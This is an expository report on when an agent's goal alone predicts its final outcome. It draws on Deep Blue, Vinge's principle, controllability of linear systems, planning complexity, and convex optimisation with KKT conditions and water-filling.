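# When an agent's goal is enough to predict where it ends up

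## Predicting where an agent ends up from what it wants

An agent is a person, organisation or program that chooses among options to do well by some goal. We can predict what an agent will bring about in two ways. One is to replay its search by looking at the options it would look at, scoring them as it would, and seeing which scores best. The other is to work out from the goal which outcome scores best, without considering how the agent finds it. For example, a shopkeeper can predict that a customer who wants the cheapest kettle will leave with the one at £15, whichever end of the shelf he starts from. The second method can save a lot of work, but only for some goals, and identifying those goals is mostly a mathematical problem.

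The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996 and beat him in a rematch in May 1997. Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, interviewed its makers three weeks after the first match. Murray Campbell, the best chess player among them, found the machine's moves hard to explain even afterwards, because each came from a search of about 20 billion moves. Joseph Hoane, a programmer, said that any cheap commercial chess program could easily beat him. So Deep Blue's makers could not have predicted its next move. But they knew that it chose moves to reach positions that were good for its own side, and against almost any opponent it would succeed. The result against Kasparov was harder to predict. Before the first match, some people forecast that he would win 6–0, and others that the machine would win by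 a large margin.

### Why predicting the moves takes as much skill as making them

There is a short argument that the programmers could not have done better. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI alignment, states more generally that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

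The condition about perfect play matters because the argument may fail without it. A companion entry, Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, allows for this in a domain that is extremely simple and closed, where people may already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, and a child who has learned the game can forecast the result for any opponent, however clever. Chess is unsolved, but tables of perfect play exist for endings with up to seven pieces, and someone with the tables knows as much about those endings as any machine can. The exception also covers some much larger problems, because a known method can sometimes quickly find the best of billions of options.

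A reader commenting on the entry on Vinge's Principle objects, fairly, that anyone with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and get its exact moves. That is roughly true, but a single move could require checking 20 billion positions, which would take about 634 years at one position a second. The principle is about predictors with limited computing power, and it does not apply to one who has a copy of the program and as much computing power as the agent. Even a copy might not give the exact moves, since Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the machine's makers, told Horgan that the same program on the same hardware in the same position might behave differently, because many processors were searching at once.

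Arbital calls this state of mind, less sure of the moves and more sure of the result, Vingean uncertainty. In one thought experiment, Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5 per cent chance. A second player, RandomBlue, draws each move at random from the spectator's own forecast. The spectator's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly. If a better-informed spectator thinks a move unlikely, it is probably a good move the spectator underrated if Deep Blue plays it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. So the spectator forecasts the result by knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, not by adding up forecasts of single moves, at least if the spectator lacks the computing power to follow every line of play to its end.

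In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he can predict that it will end up at the airport, and he could do so just as well if the friend lived on the other side of town. The prediction is justified only if he assumes that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

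### Four things one may want to predict

Someone might want to predict several things about the airport ride, and knowing the goal can be enough to predict one of them but not the others. For example, a courier walking through a city with a square grid of streets has to reach an address ten blocks east and ten blocks north by the shortest route. Her feasible set, the options open to her, is all the routes through the streets. Under her goal, each route's score depends on its length, and any route with the best score is an optimum.

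Without a map, we can predict from the courier's goal that the optimal value, meaning the score of an optimum, is 20 blocks, and that she will end up at the address. We can't predict her sequence of actions. A shortest route consists of ten blocks east and ten north in any order, so there are 184,756 equally short routes, and the goal gives no reason to expect one over another. We also can't predict her computation from the goal, such as whether she studies a map, asks a passer-by, or simply walks east until she is level with the address and then turns north. This would be true even if there were only one shortest route.

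Someone who can follow the agent's computation step by step also knows its actions, and someone who knows the actions, in a world that responds predictably, can work out the final state. The reverse does not hold. An observer can also know the optimal value without knowing the final state, or the final state without the optimal value. If a driver wants the cheapest petrol and two stations in town charge the same lowest price, an observer can predict the bill but not the station. Yudkowsky, as a passenger being driven to the airport, knows where he will end up but not how long the drive will take. In the board game Hex, mathematicians have proved that the first player can always force a win, but the proof does not show how.

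Whether someone needs to predict an agent's final outcome or its next action depends on why they are asking. A passenger in a car needs to know the destination, but a pedestrian about to step off the kerb needs to know the next turn, and knowing that the car is bound for the airport is not much help. A goal can at most determine what the best outcome is, and the agent may fall short of it, as Deep Blue did when it lost its 1996 match against Garry Kasparov.

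### What counts as cheap

Predicting where an agent ends up from its goal is only worthwhile if the calculation is easy, and a calculation can be easy by one measure and hard by another. One measure is the total number of elementary steps. Another is the number of steps that must run one after another, however many helpers there are. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, but half a million helpers adding in pairs can finish in 20 rounds, since each round halves the count. Following a trail of clues, where each clue gives the location of the next, may take far fewer steps, but helpers can't speed it up because nobody can start on clue seven before someone has found clue six.

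The remaining measure is the work per question after preparation. The chess tables for seven pieces took a vast amount of computing to build, but the best move in any position they cover can now be looked up. Computer scientists use the term amortised cost for the work per question when the preparation is spread over all the questions. Whether the preparation is worthwhile depends on how many questions will come.

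*Belief in Intelligence* gives a small example in which prediction is easy in every respect. A coin lies heads up on a table and turns over every minute. To predict which side it will show after a hundred minutes, or a hundred million, one only needs to know whether the number is even.

### Twenty choices, separate or interlocking

How easy it is to work out where a goal leads depends largely on how its parts interact. Suppose a retailer wants the most total profit and is deciding whether to open a shop in each of 20 towns. If each shop's profit doesn't depend on which other shops open, a predictor can treat the problem as 20 separate yes-or-no questions. The retailer will open only the shops that would make money.

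If the shops take customers from each other and share warehouses, whether a shop in Leeds is worth opening depends on York, which depends on Hull, which depends on Leeds. In the worst case, the only way to find the best combination is to compare them all. With 20 towns there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer can check in a moment. With 60 towns there are about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$, which would take 36 years at a billion a second, whereas 60 separate shops would require only 60 easy decisions. Often, though, the links between choices follow a pattern that a clever method can exploit once someone recognises it.

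Computer scientists call the retailer's general question a problem, and a concrete case with specific towns and profits an instance. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. For 60 towns, the square is 3,600 and the cube is 216,000, both far smaller than $2^{60}$.

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which takes a computer almost no time. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The travelling salesman's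 problem, visiting every city on a list by the shortest tour, is also NP-hard, as are tens of thousands of others. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all the others.

No one has proved that such a method is impossible. Fortnow believes that it is, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence at 96 per cent. Many hardness results used to rest on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false settings that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each, and says that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables *n*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, and OpenAI refuted it too. These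 refutations do not yet change what a predictor can do. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

NP-hardness describes a problem as a whole, and particular instances may be easy. Fortnow similarly says that a problem could be hard in principle while programs still work well on the cases people care about. When an instance is hard, both the agent and the predictor have trouble finding the optimum. The agent will probably stop short of it, at a point that depends on how it searched, which the goal doesn't specify.

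P-complete problems are hard in a milder way. They can be solved in polynomial time, but probably not in a small number of parallel steps, so they resemble the trail of clues. Some problems of planning under uncertainty are P-complete. These problems are no obstacle for a predictor with plenty of time, but they are for one that has to answer in a fixed, small number of steps.

### Why the question came up in AI

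Language models are predictors of that kind. They learn by predicting the next word of an enormous body of text, much of it by people who were trying to get something done. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argued against the common view that a system trained to imitate human text could not become more capable than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples was a hypothetical list on the internet that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to pick the primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Likewise, people may spend hours or days writing a passage that GPT-4, the model of the time, had to predict in some 200 serial steps, "or however many layers it's got". Yudkowsky concluded that predicting people's text is a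 harder task than being a person.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that a model trained this way could become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he thought the training task alone didn't determine whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. For example, one can ask a model directly for the outcome of a news story, or ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second answer is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought. In this report's terms, such a model is replaying the agent's search. A model that thinks in order to predict can use any shortcut it has learned, such as working from the person's goal.

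Another reply in the discussion narrows Yudkowsky's claim a little further. Its example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is extremely hard, yet a player who wins a third of the time has done nothing remarkable. Yudkowsky's argument is right about what perfect prediction would require, but only testing can show how a given model makes its predictions and how close to perfect they are.

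### The order of the checks

For someone with a goal in hand, it makes sense to start with the checks that ask least of the goal and its numbers.

1. Does the goal name a state to reach, and can the agent reach it? If so, the final state follows at once.
2. Is the objective convex? For a goal of making something as small as possible, this means that a straight line between two options stays inside the feasible set, and that the score along it never rises above the line joining their two scores. A search that only ever goes downhill then cannot get stuck in a false bottom.
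3. Does taking the best next item each time, and never reconsidering, lead to the best whole?
4. Does the problem break into states, so that one can start from the end and work backwards?
5. Is there one optimum or several, and does it stay the optimum when the numbers shift a little?
6. If questions about many different goals are coming, can one pay for the computation once, in advance?

If the answers to questions 1 to 4 are all no, the predictor usually has to use search or settle for predicting that the agent will probably do well at its goal, without being able to say how. Deep Blue's programmers could make this kind of forecast.

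## Goals that name a state the agent can reach

Some goals describe a condition that the agent can meet completely, such as "get to the airport", "keep the house at 20 °C" or "put the red block on the green block". If the agent is competent and can bring the condition about, we can predict without any calculation that the condition will be met. "Earn as much money as possible" isn't this kind of goal, since any bank balance could be higher.

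### Systems that return to a target

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) uses AI researcher Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system. Such a system tends to move from any state in a broad set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set, the target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

A house with a heater and a thermostat set to 20 °C is a simple example. The target set is a narrow band around 20 °C, and the basin is every temperature from which the house returns to that band. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the temperature drops, the heater comes on, and the house returns to 20 °C. The basin also has an edge, because on a night so cold that heat escapes faster than the heater can replace it, the house settles at a lower temperature.

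Flint's larger example is a building crew with a pile of timber. If someone moves the timber ten feet to the left, the crew still ends up with a house, and someone who has seen the blueprint can describe that house without knowing which wall will go up first. By contrast, nudging one billiard ball while the others are still rolling changes where they all come to rest.

The definition applies to the whole system and doesn't require a separate part that does the choosing, so a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page by the research group Dovetail, accepts this consequence and keeps the word "agent" for a more interesting class of optimisers. Including the ball is no problem for prediction either, since the forecast is just as good whether or not the ball wants anything. The page also lists a harder case, the cap on a water bottle,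 which keeps the water within a tiny part of the space it could otherwise occupy. Flint's definition excludes the cap because a drop outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

A more serious objection is that the definition depends on how we choose the state space, the list of things that can vary. Suppose someone adds 100 indicator lights to the thermostat and wires them all to switch off every second. The number of possible states goes up by a factor of $2^{100}$, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, while the target set stays the same size, because it has every light off. If we measure the strength of an optimising system by how much larger its basin is than its target, the lights make the thermostat stronger by the same factor without making the house any warmer. Describing the house in more detail can also make the narrowing disappear. Warm air has more possible arrangements of its molecules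 than cold air, so at the molecular level the heater moves the house into a larger set of states.

*Defining optimization* raises a related problem. One could claim that the exact outcome of any sequence of events was the target all along. According to the page, nobody has yet found a formal definition that the field accepts. This matters a lot when trying to infer a goal from a system's behaviour or compare the strength of two systems. It matters less when the goal is already known, because the goal specifies which variables to predict. The number of lights someone attaches doesn't affect whether the forecast "20 °C" is right.

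Predicting where a system ends up requires knowing the target it actually steers by, which may differ from the official one. If a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees low, the house will settle at 22 °C with the dial set to 20.

### Whether the state is within reach

Naming the target costs nothing, so any difficulty is now in deciding whether the agent can reach it. For one large class of systems there is a cheap test. A linear system has a state $x$, which is a list of $n$ numbers, and an input $u$, which the agent controls. The state changes according to

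$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$$

where the matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself and the matrix $B$ describes how the input pushes it. Braslavsky, in *Control Systems Design*, a lecture course at the University of Newcastle in Australia, calls such a system controllable if, for any starting state and any final state, some input takes the system from one to the other in a finite time. The definition leaves the path open. The system is controllable exactly when

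$$\text{rank}\,[\,B \;\; AB \;\; A^2B \;\; \dots \;\; A^{n-1}B\,] = n$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. The input can push the state directly along $B$, and the system's own motion then carries that push along $AB$, $A^2B$, and so on. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every higher power of $A$ is a combination of the powers up to $A^{n-1}$, so columns after $A^{n-1}B$ add no new direction. If $n$ of the columns are independent, the agent can reach any state. For a system with 100 variables and one input, the test takes about 1.3 million multiplications, which is very little work for a computer.

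LTH's *Linear Systems, 2019* (2019), a set of lecture slides from Lund University's engineering faculty, includes an example that fails the test. Two identical tanks stand side by side, and one pipe feeds both at the same rate $u$. Each tank leaks at a rate equal to its level, so that

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + u$$

Here $B$ is the column $(1, 1)$ and $AB$ is $(-1, -1)$, which points along the same line. The rank is 1, but the system has two variables, so it is not controllable. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the input, so the difference between the levels shrinks at a rate the agent cannot change. If both tanks start empty, their levels stay equal.

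Suppose the agent in charge of the pipe wants levels of 5 and 3. Starting from empty tanks, it can only reach states of the form $(c, c)$, so it can't reach its goal, and the goal can't serve as the prediction. Where the agent ends up depends on how it scores the states it can reach. If it minimises the sum of squared errors, $(c-5)^2 + (c-3)^2$, it will hold both tanks at 4 by setting the inflow to 4. If it gives the first tank's squared error three times the weight, it will hold them at 4.5. If it minimises the sum of the distances, $|c-5| + |c-3|$, every level from 3 to 5 is equally good, so its goal doesn't predict which one it will choose.

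Braslavsky describes an electrical version of the same trap, in which one voltage source charges two identical branches of a circuit and the two voltages always match. MIT course notes give the general rule that no input can steer several variables independently if their responses to the input are linearly related.

The Lund slides compare the identical tanks with a pair in which the second tank loses water twice as fast as the first at the same level. For this pair, $AB$ is $(-1, -2)$, the rank is 2, and the agent can reach levels of 5 and 3. One way is to pour 8.33 units quickly into each tank and wait 0.51 time units, by which point the first has drained to 5 and the second to 3.

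But a moment later both levels are lower. A constant inflow $u$ holds the tanks at $u$ and $u/2$, so no inflow holds them at 5 and 3. The Lund slides mention a stricter definition of controllability, which requires that the agent can make any state an equilibrium, but set it aside as less fruitful. The stricter definition is often the relevant one for predicting where an agent ends up. An agent that wants to stay as close as possible to 5 and 3, measured by the sum of squared differences, will settle on an inflow of 5.2, which holds the levels at 5.2 and 2.6.

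The rank test also doesn't account for how much input the agent has. Suppose the second tank leaks only 1 per cent faster than the first. The rank is still 2, but the agent has to wait about 51 time units for the levels to drift far enough apart, and it must pour about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ units into each tank to have anything left by then. Braslavsky detects such cases by calculating the least energy that will take the system to a given state. As a system gets closer to failing the rank test, the energy needed for some states grows without limit. Someone predicting a real agent should therefore check this energy as well as the rank.

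### When actions come in steps

Many goals involve separate actions rather than a continuous flow, which can make it very hard to decide whether the goal can be reached. The classic model is STRIPS, an early language for automated planning. A state is a list of conditions that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the conditions it makes true or false. Flying to Rome might require "at the airport" and "has a ticket", and make "in Rome" true and "at the airport" false. The goal is a list of conditions that must hold at the end.

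In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. They are all NP-hard, and most researchers think they are harder than the NP-hard problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the group of 300 mutual friends.

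A program can check whether a plan exists without using much memory. Suppose we want to know whether some plan of at most 1,000 steps leads from one state to another. The program can try every possible halfway state, checking for each whether 500 steps are enough to reach it and another 500 to finish. It can split those checks in half again, and so on, so it only has to store about ten halfway states at a time. But the search may take a very long time, because 100 conditions allow $2^{100}$ states to try at every level, and the shortest plan may itself be exponentially long.

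Bylander's proof of hardness turns each step of a computer with limited memory into a planning action, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer's run ends in a certain way. A fast general test for reachability would therefore also predict the result of any such computation quickly. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

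A few restrictions make it easy to tell whether an agent can reach its goal. The most useful one for a predictor is that actions never undo anything and never require a condition to be false. Someone collecting qualifications is roughly in this position, because each certificate opens up further courses and none expires. The predictor can start with a list of the conditions that already hold, add the effects of every available action, and repeat until nothing new appears. If the goal is on the final list, the agent can reach it. This takes polynomial time, because the predictor adds each condition at most once.

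A predictor can also learn that a state is reachable without calculating whether it is. On his way to the airport, Yudkowsky didn't need to study the road network, because he knew that people drive there every day. This evidence is only available for goals that someone has already achieved from a similar starting point.

### Known end, unknown route

The blocks world, a standard test problem in planning research, shows that we can tell whether an agent can reach a goal without knowing which route it will take. Some cubes stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and an agent can move one cube at a time, provided that nothing is on top of it. The goal specifies which cube should be on which. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, showed that reachability is very easy to check when the table has room for every cube. A goal is then reachable if and only if it mentions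 only cubes that exist and does not contradict itself, for example by putting two cubes directly on the same cube. The agent can reach any such goal by putting every cube on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per cube.

Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. Before Gupta and Nau proved this, they asked several prominent planning researchers about the case where the goal completely describes the final state. Some thought the problem was obviously easy and others thought it was obviously difficult.

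The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose that cube A is on C and D is on E, and the agent wants A on E and D on C. It can't move A to E until D is off E, or D to C until A is off C. Either A or D can be moved to the table first, but one of them must be, so the shortest plan takes three moves. With many cubes, deadlocks overlap, and a single move to the table may resolve several of them. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, proved that choosing the smallest set of such moves is as hard as a known NP-hard problem about breaking all the cycles in a network. Always picking the move that resolves the most deadlocks doesn't reliably give the shortest plan.

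If 100 cubes are out of place, each must move at least once and none needs to move more than twice, so a competent agent will take between 100 and 200 moves. The final state is certain if the goal fully specifies it, though it may be infeasible to work out the exact number and order of moves. Helmert (2001) argued that because finding a plan can be easy when finding the best one is infeasible, planning problems should be studied domain by domain, starting with the benchmarks from the 1998 and 2000 planning competitions.

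Small changes to the rules can make an easily described goal practically unreachable. Gupta and Nau found that the shortest plan can be exponentially long if the table has limited room, the cubes differ in size, and no cube may sit on a smaller one. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs under the same kind of rule. With 64 discs, this takes $2^{64} - 1$ moves, or about 585 billion years at one move a second. It would therefore be wrong to predict that the player will finish, even though a plan exists.

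### How much the goal tells the predictor

A goal can be reachable and still give little information about the final state. Even if we know that Deep Blue will win a game of chess, we can't predict the final position, because many positions are checkmates and the opponent may resign before reaching one. In the blocks world, by contrast, we can predict where every cube will be from a completely specified goal.

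Wentworth's article gives a way to measure this difference. In information theory, an efficient code uses short descriptions for likely states and long ones for unlikely states. A state with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a state with a 1 in 8 chance takes three. A code can be designed for a world in which the agent has usually achieved its goal. If the goal is a finished house, this code gives a short description to a building site with a house on it and a long one to a site with a pile of timber, so the crew shortens the site's description by building the house.

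Wentworth showed that maximising any expected score is equivalent to shortening a description in this way. Let $u(x)$ be the score of state $x$, and give each state the probability

$$P(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}$$

The description of $x$ then takes $\log_2 \sum_y 2^{u(y)} - u(x)$ bits. The sum is the same for every state, so each extra point of score shortens the description by one bit. The agent with the highest average score therefore also has the shortest average description. For example, if three states score 2, 1 and 0, the sum is 7 and the descriptions take 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. If there are infinitely many states, the sum may be infinite, and Wentworth then compares only the differences in length between states.

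When a goal names a set of target states, and $K$ of $N$ equally likely states are in that set, learning that the agent has succeeded gives the predictor $\log_2(N/K)$ bits of information. For example, learning that a courier has delivered to the one correct address out of 1,024 equally likely addresses gives 10 bits.

A commenter on Wentworth's article objected that an agent may shorten the description of the world by only a tiny amount. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the world, and the agent dislikes a quarter of the possible states, scattered at random, and is happy with the rest. Once the agent has succeeded, describing the world still takes 99.58 bits. The commenter concluded that shortening descriptions was a poor account of optimisation in general. Wentworth replied that the small number is correct, because so many states satisfy such an agent. Wentworth's reading is the useful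 one for prediction, since knowing the agent's goal removes less than half a bit of our uncertainty about the final state.

The same commenter pointed out that the measure doesn't account for effort. In a wall of 100 cubbyholes, ten rows of ten, one person wants ten heavy rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Either goal picks out one arrangement from about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$, which is 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more work. Wentworth answered that a full account would include what else the energy could have achieved. That may answer the objection, but anyone predicting the outcome still has to judge separately how informative a goal is and how likely the agent is to achieve it.

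A goal also leaves open everything it doesn't mention. Suppose cube A is on B, cubes C and D are on the table, and the goal is only that B should be on C. The agent must first take A off B, and it can put A on the table or on D. Both plans take two moves, so we can't predict where A will end up even if we know the agent will use as few moves as possible. Gupta and Nau give a polynomial-time procedure that fills in the missing details of a goal so that any shortest plan for the completed goal is also a shortest plan for the original one. In this example the procedure puts A on the table, but an equally efficient agent might leave A on D.

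In Wentworth's framework, the code for such a goal treats every value of an unmentioned variable as equally likely. These probabilities show that the goal is indifferent between the values, and they shouldn't be used as a forecast, because side effects usually depend on the means the agent chooses. If a courier's only goal is to deliver a parcel by noon, the goal leaves the parcel's condition open, but a courier who is running late will probably handle it more roughly. To predict side effects, we need to know something about how the agent will reach its goal, which we don't need to know to predict that it will reach a named target.

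### How failure shows

If the goal is too broad, the prediction comes true but isn't useful. A predictor can check for this in advance by choosing two outcomes that need to be told apart, such as a parcel arriving intact or crushed, and asking whether both would satisfy the goal. If both would, the predictor needs a more detailed goal or some knowledge of the agent's methods.

An agent that stops early falls short of a goal it could have reached. It may have run out of time or money, or failed to find a plan that exists, which is unsurprising given Bylander's result. Such an agent ends up closer to the target when it gets more time or a larger budget. For example, a Tower of Hanoi player who has moved 20 of the 64 discs would move more of them with another year.

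If the agent can't reach its target, extra time makes no difference. The heater runs all day and the house stays at 17 °C. If someone opens a window and closes it again, and the temperature returns to 17 °C, that helps confirm that the system settles there, even though the dial is set higher. When the target is unreachable, the predictor has to know how the agent scores near misses, as with the two tanks, and find the best state it can reach.

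## Goals with a convex objective

The agent that fed two identical tanks through one pipe couldn't reach its target levels of 5 and 3, but we could work out, without searching through other levels, that it would hold both at 4. Its sum of squared errors is bowl-shaped when plotted against the level, so it is lowest where the slope is zero. This reasoning works because the sum is convex, and many goals with thousands of variables are convex too.

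### What convexity means

A set of options is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. A disc is convex, but a ring isn't, because the line between opposite sides crosses the hole. A function $f$ is convex if, for any two options $x$ and $y$ and any fraction $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$f((1-t)x + ty) \le (1-t)f(x) + t f(y)$$

The left side is the score of a mixture of the two options, and the right side is the same mixture of their scores. A problem is convex if the agent minimises a convex function over a convex feasible set. If the agent maximises its score instead, the score has to be concave, which means that its negative is convex.

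In a convex problem, the best option in its neighbourhood is also the best overall. Suppose $x$ has the lowest score $f(x)$ in its neighbourhood, but some feasible option $y$ farther away scores lower. Because the problem is convex, every point on the line from $x$ to $y$ is feasible, and the point a fraction $t$ of the way along scores at most $(1-t)f(x) + tf(y)$. This is less than $f(x)$ for any $t$ above zero. When $t$ is small enough, the point lies in the neighbourhood of $x$, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ has the lowest score there.

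Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, attributes the success of methods for convex problems to the fact that local optima are also global. An agent that keeps making small improvements therefore approaches the same optimal value wherever it starts, provided its steps are sensible. It may not reach the same option, since several options can be optimal.

### Recognising a convex goal

Three evaluations can be enough to show that a goal is not convex. The function $f(x,y) = xy$ is 0 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.25 halfway between them, so it isn't convex. But no number of successful midpoint checks proves that a function is convex. A function of one variable is convex if its second derivative is never negative. With several variables, the function must curve upwards or stay straight in every direction at every point.

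It is usually easier to build the function from pieces known to be convex. Boyd and Vandenberghe's lecture slides, *Convex Optimization*, list rules for this. A sum of convex functions is convex, and so is the maximum of several convex functions, or a convex function of a linear function.

Their example is a set of lamps lighting many small patches of a surface. The goal is to keep the brightness $I$ of every patch close to a desired brightness $D$ by minimizing the largest value of $|\log I - \log D|$ over the patches. This objective isn't convex, but the largest value of $\max(I/D, D/I)$ over the patches is, and it ranks every setting of the lamps in the same order. Minimizing it instead gives the exact best setting with a modest multiple of the computation needed to fit a straight line to data.

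There is no quick test for convexity that works for every function. Slot, Steurer and Wiedmer (2025) note in *Hesse's Redemption* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given polynomial is convex. If the building rules don't apply to a goal, it may still be convex without the predictor knowing.

### Equations that locate the optimum

Without constraints, the optimum of a smooth convex function is wherever the slope is zero. With constraints, the optimum is often at the edge of the feasible set, where the agent would like to go further but can't. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, cover both cases. Suppose the agent minimises $f(x)$ subject to constraints $g_i(x) \le 0$. The conditions require a number $\lambda_i$, called a multiplier, for each constraint, such that

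$$g_i(x) \le 0, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i g_i(x) = 0, \qquad \nabla f(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla g_i(x) = 0$$

Each multiplier measures the value, in score, of a little more room in its constraint. By the third condition, this value is zero for any constraint with room to spare. By the fourth, a small move can improve the score only by using up room in the constraints, and the value of that room exactly cancels the gain.

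If $f$ and all the $g_i$ are convex, any $x$ that satisfies these equations is optimal. To see why, let $L(y) = f(y) + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i(y)$. This is a sum of convex functions, and its slope at $x$ is zero, so $x$ is its lowest point. For any feasible $y$,

$$f(y) \ge L(y) \ge L(x) = f(x)$$

The first step holds because each $\lambda_i g_i(y)$ is zero or negative, and the last because each $\lambda_i g_i(x)$ is zero. So solving the equations proves that $x$ is at least as good as every alternative, without checking any of them.

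Conversely, the optimum is sure to satisfy the KKT conditions if some option meets every constraint with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition. (Linear constraints don't need the spare room.) Without Slater's condition, this can fail. For example, an agent that minimises $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$ has only one option, $x = 0$, so that is the optimum, but the fourth equation becomes $1 + 0 = 0$, which is false.

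Suppose an agent has £100 to spend on three goods with prices of £2, £5 and £10, and wants to maximise

$$0.5\log x + 0.3\log y + 0.2\log z$$

The logarithm is concave and the budget is linear, so the problem is convex. The agent will spend the whole budget, because more of any good raises its score. The fourth condition gives

$$\frac{0.5}{x} = 2\lambda, \qquad \frac{0.3}{y} = 5\lambda, \qquad \frac{0.2}{z} = 10\lambda$$

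So the agent spends $0.5/\lambda$ on the first good, $0.3/\lambda$ on the second and $0.2/\lambda$ on the third. The total is $1/\lambda$, which must equal 100, so $\lambda = 0.01$. The agent spends £50, £30 and £20, and buys 25, 6 and 2 units.

There are 2,156 bundles of whole units that cost £100 or less, and infinitely many if the goods are divisible, but the calculation didn't compare any of them. With a thousand goods, it would take one multiplication and one division for each good. The multiplier also gives the approximate value of one more pound, which would raise the agent's score by about 0.01 (more precisely, 0.00995). Real shoppers may not have goals like this.

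### A search over one number

In most convex problems the KKT equations have no closed-form solution, but they can still narrow the search. Narasimhan's *Water Filling in Communications* describes one example, the water-filling problem, for radio. A transmitter divides a fixed amount of power among several channels to maximize the total communication rate. If channel $i$ gets power $x_i$, its rate is $\log(\alpha_i + x_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ is a floor that is higher for noisier channels.

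By the KKT conditions, $\alpha_i + x_i$ must be the same number $W$ for every channel that gets any power, and a channel gets none if its floor is above $W$. So

$$x_i = \max(0,\; W - \alpha_i)$$

This is how water settles in a vessel with an uneven bottom, where $W$ is the water level. The predictor only has to find the $W$ that uses exactly the available power.

Suppose there are 11 units of power and four channels with floors of 1, 2, 4 and 7. The level must be between 1 and 12. The midpoint, 6.5, would use 12.5 units, which is too many. The midpoint of the lower half, 3.75, would use 4.5, which is too few. Continuing to halve the range leads to a level of 6, which gives the channels 5, 4, 2 and 0 units. Twenty trials narrow the range to about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. With 50 channels there are about $10^{15}$ ways to choose which channels get power, but the predictor still needs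 about 20 trials, each with 50 subtractions.

### What a numerical search costs

When no such shortcut exists, the predictor can use gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates the slope at the current point and takes a step in the steepest downward direction. Its speed depends on the condition number $k$, the ratio of the function's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. A round bowl has $k = 1$, and a long narrow valley has a large $k$.

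Bubeck proves that each step multiplies the squared distance to the optimum by at most $1 - 1/k$ if the step size is the inverse of the largest curvature. Making the squared distance a million times smaller then takes at most 20 steps when $k = 2$ and at most 1,375 when $k = 100$. When $k = 1$, a single step can be enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of $x^2$, where a step of half the slope lands on the minimum from any starting point.

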